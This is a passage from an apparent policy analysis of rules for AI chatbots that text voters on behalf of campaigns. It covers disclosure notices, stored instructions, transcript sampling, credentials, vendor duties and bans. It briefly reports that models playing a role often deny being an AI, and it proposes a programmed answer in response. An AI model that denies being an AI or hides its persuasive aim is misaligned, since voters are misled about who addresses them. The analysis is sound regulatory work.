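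A small sample can be useful. Suppose an agent makes an improper promise in 1% of its conversations. If a regulator reads 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one such promise is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the agent made the promise in only 0.1% of conversations, the chance would fall to 26%. A sample of 300 would have been 3% of the Wisconsin conversations. For Fares First, which might have 300 to 600 conversations, it would be at least half.

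A campaign could delete awkward conversations before handing over its files. A regulator could check for this if campaigns had to keep a list of numbers, as Canada requires for telephone calls. It could contact a few voters on the list and compare their copies with the campaign's.

The main objection to sampling is privacy, since voters reveal their politics in these chats and sometimes their health or money troubles. The American digital rights group CDT (2024) acknowledges that giving researchers chat logs can cause significant privacy problems, and suggests two safeguards. In a data clean room, researchers analyse the logs on a controlled system. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can pick out an individual. With differential privacy, a regulator could count how often an agent mentioned taxes but not read what it promised, so checking promises would need the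 clean room. Voters also need to know that a regulator might read the chat, which may make some less frank.

A public archive could avoid most of this by listing only each deployment's sponsor, dates, channel and instructions, and leaving transcripts private. Who Targets Me wants data on online adverts to be available within 24 to 72 hours. The same deadline would suit a list of agents, because a campaign gains most from conversations held just before polling day.

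### Telling voters the aim

Lin's notice would not tell voters that the chatbot has been instructed to change their minds, which is the disclosure that has had the clearest effect on persuasion in experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who found that a notice disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade halved its effect, propose adding the chatbot's aim and instructions to the AI notice. Their model is the EU's political advertising rules.

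A regulator could audit such a notice only by checking it against the agent's stored instructions, so the notice works best if a record is also kept. A small group would have to add only one sentence, but would lose some goodwill. The easiest way to evade the duty is to use vague wording such as "here to discuss local issues", so the law would have to set the exact wording and require the name of the candidate or side. The notice would also make honest public information campaigns less persuasive, unless the duty covered only messages about elections.

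### Proving whose agent it is

A verifiable credential is a digital certificate that a computer can check. As *Binding Agent ID* (2025) explains, an issuer signs a claim, the holder stores it and shows only the part needed, and a verifier checks the signature against a register. An election regulator could issue one to the Civic Party's agent, and Sam's phone could confirm that the agent belongs to the party. The European Commission suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets for this purpose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tagging an agent's internet calls with the identity of whoever controls it.

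Credentials could also help with anonymity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese design in which one state body records who a person is and another records which agent belongs to that person's reference code. The agent's credential proves only that it is "bound to a verified principal". A campaigner like Margaret McIntyre could run an agent without giving voters her name, and an investigator would need records from both bodies to trace it to her. The protection is weak if both bodies answer to the same government, so a democracy would probably want an independent body to hold one set of records.

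A credential does not prove what the agent has been told, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no available technique can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. The Chinese design also does not stop anyone from running an agent without a credential. A missing credential would be informative only if nearly all honest campaigns used one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues, in a model policy brief for India's Election Commission, that if parties signed every recording they published, an unsigned "leak" would look suspicious. An ordinary text message has nowhere to show a signature, so for now credentials suit websites and apps better.

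### Putting the duty on suppliers

A regulator can watch a few dozen vendors more easily than thousands of campaigns. The EU already makes the provider of an AI system responsible for the AI notice, and Canada's identification rule for calling firms could extend to companies that run texting agents. A vendor would build the notice and the record into its product once, which would spare small campaigns most of the work.

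Some model companies go further and ban the activity. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, though campaigns may use its tools for drafting, translation and similar work that people direct. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Anthropic has a similar range of election rules and Perplexity bars campaign use, while xAI had no clear policy. A vendor can therefore switch to a permissive company or a downloadable model. CBS News reported that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with texting agents by late October, so company policies had evidently not stopped the practice.

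Vendors may also leave the market if a duty is too heavy. Who Targets Me reports that Google stopped taking political adverts in Brazil in 2024, as it has elsewhere. If chatbot vendors did the same, large parties could build their own agents, but most small campaigns could not.

| Design | What the voter learns | Can a regulator check it? | Cost to a small campaigner | Privacy and anonymity | Ways round it |
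|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent notice of AI and sponsor | Who is speaking, but not why | Easily on a website, poorly by text | One line | Exposes individuals unless exempt | Front groups, covert operators |
| Itemised costs | Nothing during the chat | Yes, from invoices | Some bookkeeping | Little effect | Free tools |
| Stored instructions and sampled transcripts | Nothing directly | Yes, if the files are complete | Cheap storage, harder legal duties | Transcripts reveal voters' politics | Never registering |
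| Notice of aim | Most | Only against stored instructions | One sentence and some goodwill | As for the sponsor notice, if combined with it | Vague wording |
| Credentials | Something, if their device shows it | Yes for identity, no for aim | Registration | Can protect anonymity | Agents without one |
| Duties on suppliers | Whatever notice the supplier adds | Yes, since there are few firms | Low, unless suppliers leave | Suppliers hold clients' identity papers | In-house or downloadable models |

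### A draft for a party's chatbot

Suppose the Civic Party texts 6,000 voters in Ward 4, and an AI agent handles the replies. A notice combining Lin's contents with a statement of aim could open the conversation:

"I'm an AI, not a person. The Civic Party, 4 High Street, pays for me and has told me to persuade you to vote for Dana Reyes. Reply STOP to end."

That disclosure is 143 characters long, so it fits in one SMS, but the question about buses would have to go in the next one. No banner can stay on screen in a text thread, so each later reply could begin "AI for the Civic Party". The label takes 22 characters, or 14% of a message, and would still appear if somebody forwarded a screenshot of the twelfth reply. The European Commission warns that people stop noticing notices that appear too often, so a regulator might prefer a reminder every few messages.

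If Sam asks "who are you working for?", the agent could answer, "The Civic Party. I'm an AI, and the party has instructed me to persuade you to vote for Dana Reyes, so I'm not neutral. Text HUMAN to reach a member of staff." The vendor should program in this answer, because models playing a role often deny being an AI. The agent should also give it when Sam asks something like "are you married?", since most people do not ask directly whether they are talking to an AI.

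The party would keep a record along these lines:

- **Responsibility:** the Civic Party, with the name and address of the official who authorised the agent.
- **Deployment:** SMS to 6,000 numbers in Ward 4, with start and end dates, the vendor and the model.
- **Aim:** to persuade recipients to vote for Dana Reyes, with details of any training or reply selection used to make the agent more persuasive.
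- **Limits:** no discouraging anyone from voting, no claims about opponents outside an approved list, and official links for polling dates and places.
- **Handover:** a member of staff takes over if a voter asks for a person or seems distressed.
- **Versions:** every earlier set of instructions, with the dates of use.
- **Conversations:** transcripts filed under codes, with phone numbers kept separately, and deletion of both after a year unless the regulator asks for them.

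Some of these parts have experimental support and others are judgment.

| Part | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Saying it is an AI | Judgment. In experiments it barely changed persuasion when people already knew, and nobody has tested it in campaign texts. |
| Sponsor in the opening text | Indirect support from adverts, where the name at the top seemed to matter more than the small print. Nobody has tested a party's name on a chatbot. |
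| Street address | Judgment, following imprint law. |
| "Told me to persuade you" | The best experimental support, but for a much longer card that people had to keep on screen for ten seconds. |
| Repeating "AI for the Civic Party" | Judgment. |
| Programmed answer | Tests show that models often deny being an AI. The wording is judgment. |
| Stored instructions and transcripts | Judgment, with a precedent in Canada's telephone rules. |
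| Deletion after a year | Judgment, borrowed from the period for which Canadian campaigns keep call scripts. |

### The case against a special rule

Ordinary election law could do much of this without mentioning AI. British ministers could try to bring SMS within the imprint rules through secondary legislation, and Canada's Parliament could extend taglines to a party's own website. Both changes would also cover human texters and static pages. The case for relying on ordinary law is good for sponsor notices, since voters have the same interest in knowing who is behind a message whether or not an AI wrote it. It is weaker for records, because a human caller's script shows roughly what the caller says, but an agent's instructions do not.

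Another objection is that the danger is too small to justify a new law. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that commentators have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections, because it is hard to reach large numbers of people and hard to persuade them. Its evidence comes from the 2024 elections, before the growth in AI texting agents, but the low reply rates in 2026 support its argument. Those rates are a reason to keep the rule light, but there is still a case for telling each voter who is addressing them, and a few dozen votes can decide a council election.

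Voters may ignore the notices, as many seem to ignore imprints, and campaigns may omit them, as many British campaigners omitted imprints in 2024. But even if nobody reads the notices, leaving one out is a simple offence for a regulator to prove, and stored transcripts are still useful.

The fairness objection is harder to answer. Campaigns that comply would lose some goodwill and persuasive power, while a covert operator would lose neither. Voters might even trust an agent more because it carried no notice. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on honest campaigns by making vendors do the technical work and exempting volunteers who write their own messages. A small group could easily store its conversations, since 600 of them at 1,000 words each take up about four megabytes. Protecting a file of voters' political opinions would be harder, so it might be better for the vendor or the regulator to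 hold it. Lawmakers could also punish a false denial of being an AI more heavily than a missing notice, but none of these measures would affect an operator whom nobody detects.

In the United States, a disclosure duty also faces a constitutional objection. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that state laws on AI election content often restrict core political speech, and cites the ruling against California's deepfake law. Requiring a short notice on a committee's own agent should be much easier to defend than that law was, but requiring an unregistered individual to state an aim would be legally risky.

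### Banning or capping AI persuasion

Some would prefer to ban AI persuasion. Brazil has barred companies' AI systems from recommending candidates, and OpenAI's policy is a similar private ban. A ban would not depend on voters reading a disclosure, but it would first stop campaigns that are open about using AI, including ones like Ashley's, which disclosed this in its opening sentence.

Enforcing a ban also requires a way to tell what an AI wrote. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the British government refused to ban such deepfakes because there is no reliable way to identify AI content. A typed message offers even fewer clues than a video. An AI notice rule has the same problem, but regulators can enforce a sponsor notice without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

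*Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73*, proposes a broader ban, which the House of Lords has not yet considered. It would extend the UK prohibition on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio services, including YouTube and smart speakers. The ban would stop a party from buying an advert that invited smart-speaker owners to talk to its chatbot, but the party could still text them. It might therefore push more campaign money towards AI agents that send texts.

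A cap is a milder option. Canada and Britain already limit spending, but Who Targets Me argues that cheap digital communication has broken the link between money and reach. Lawmakers could instead limit the number of voters an agent contacts, which a regulator could count using telephone lists like Canada's. They could also limit the length of each exchange. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single written message achieved about two-thirds of a full conversation's effect, so restricting agents to one message might reduce their effect by about a third. It would also prevent voters from asking the agent questions, including who it works for.
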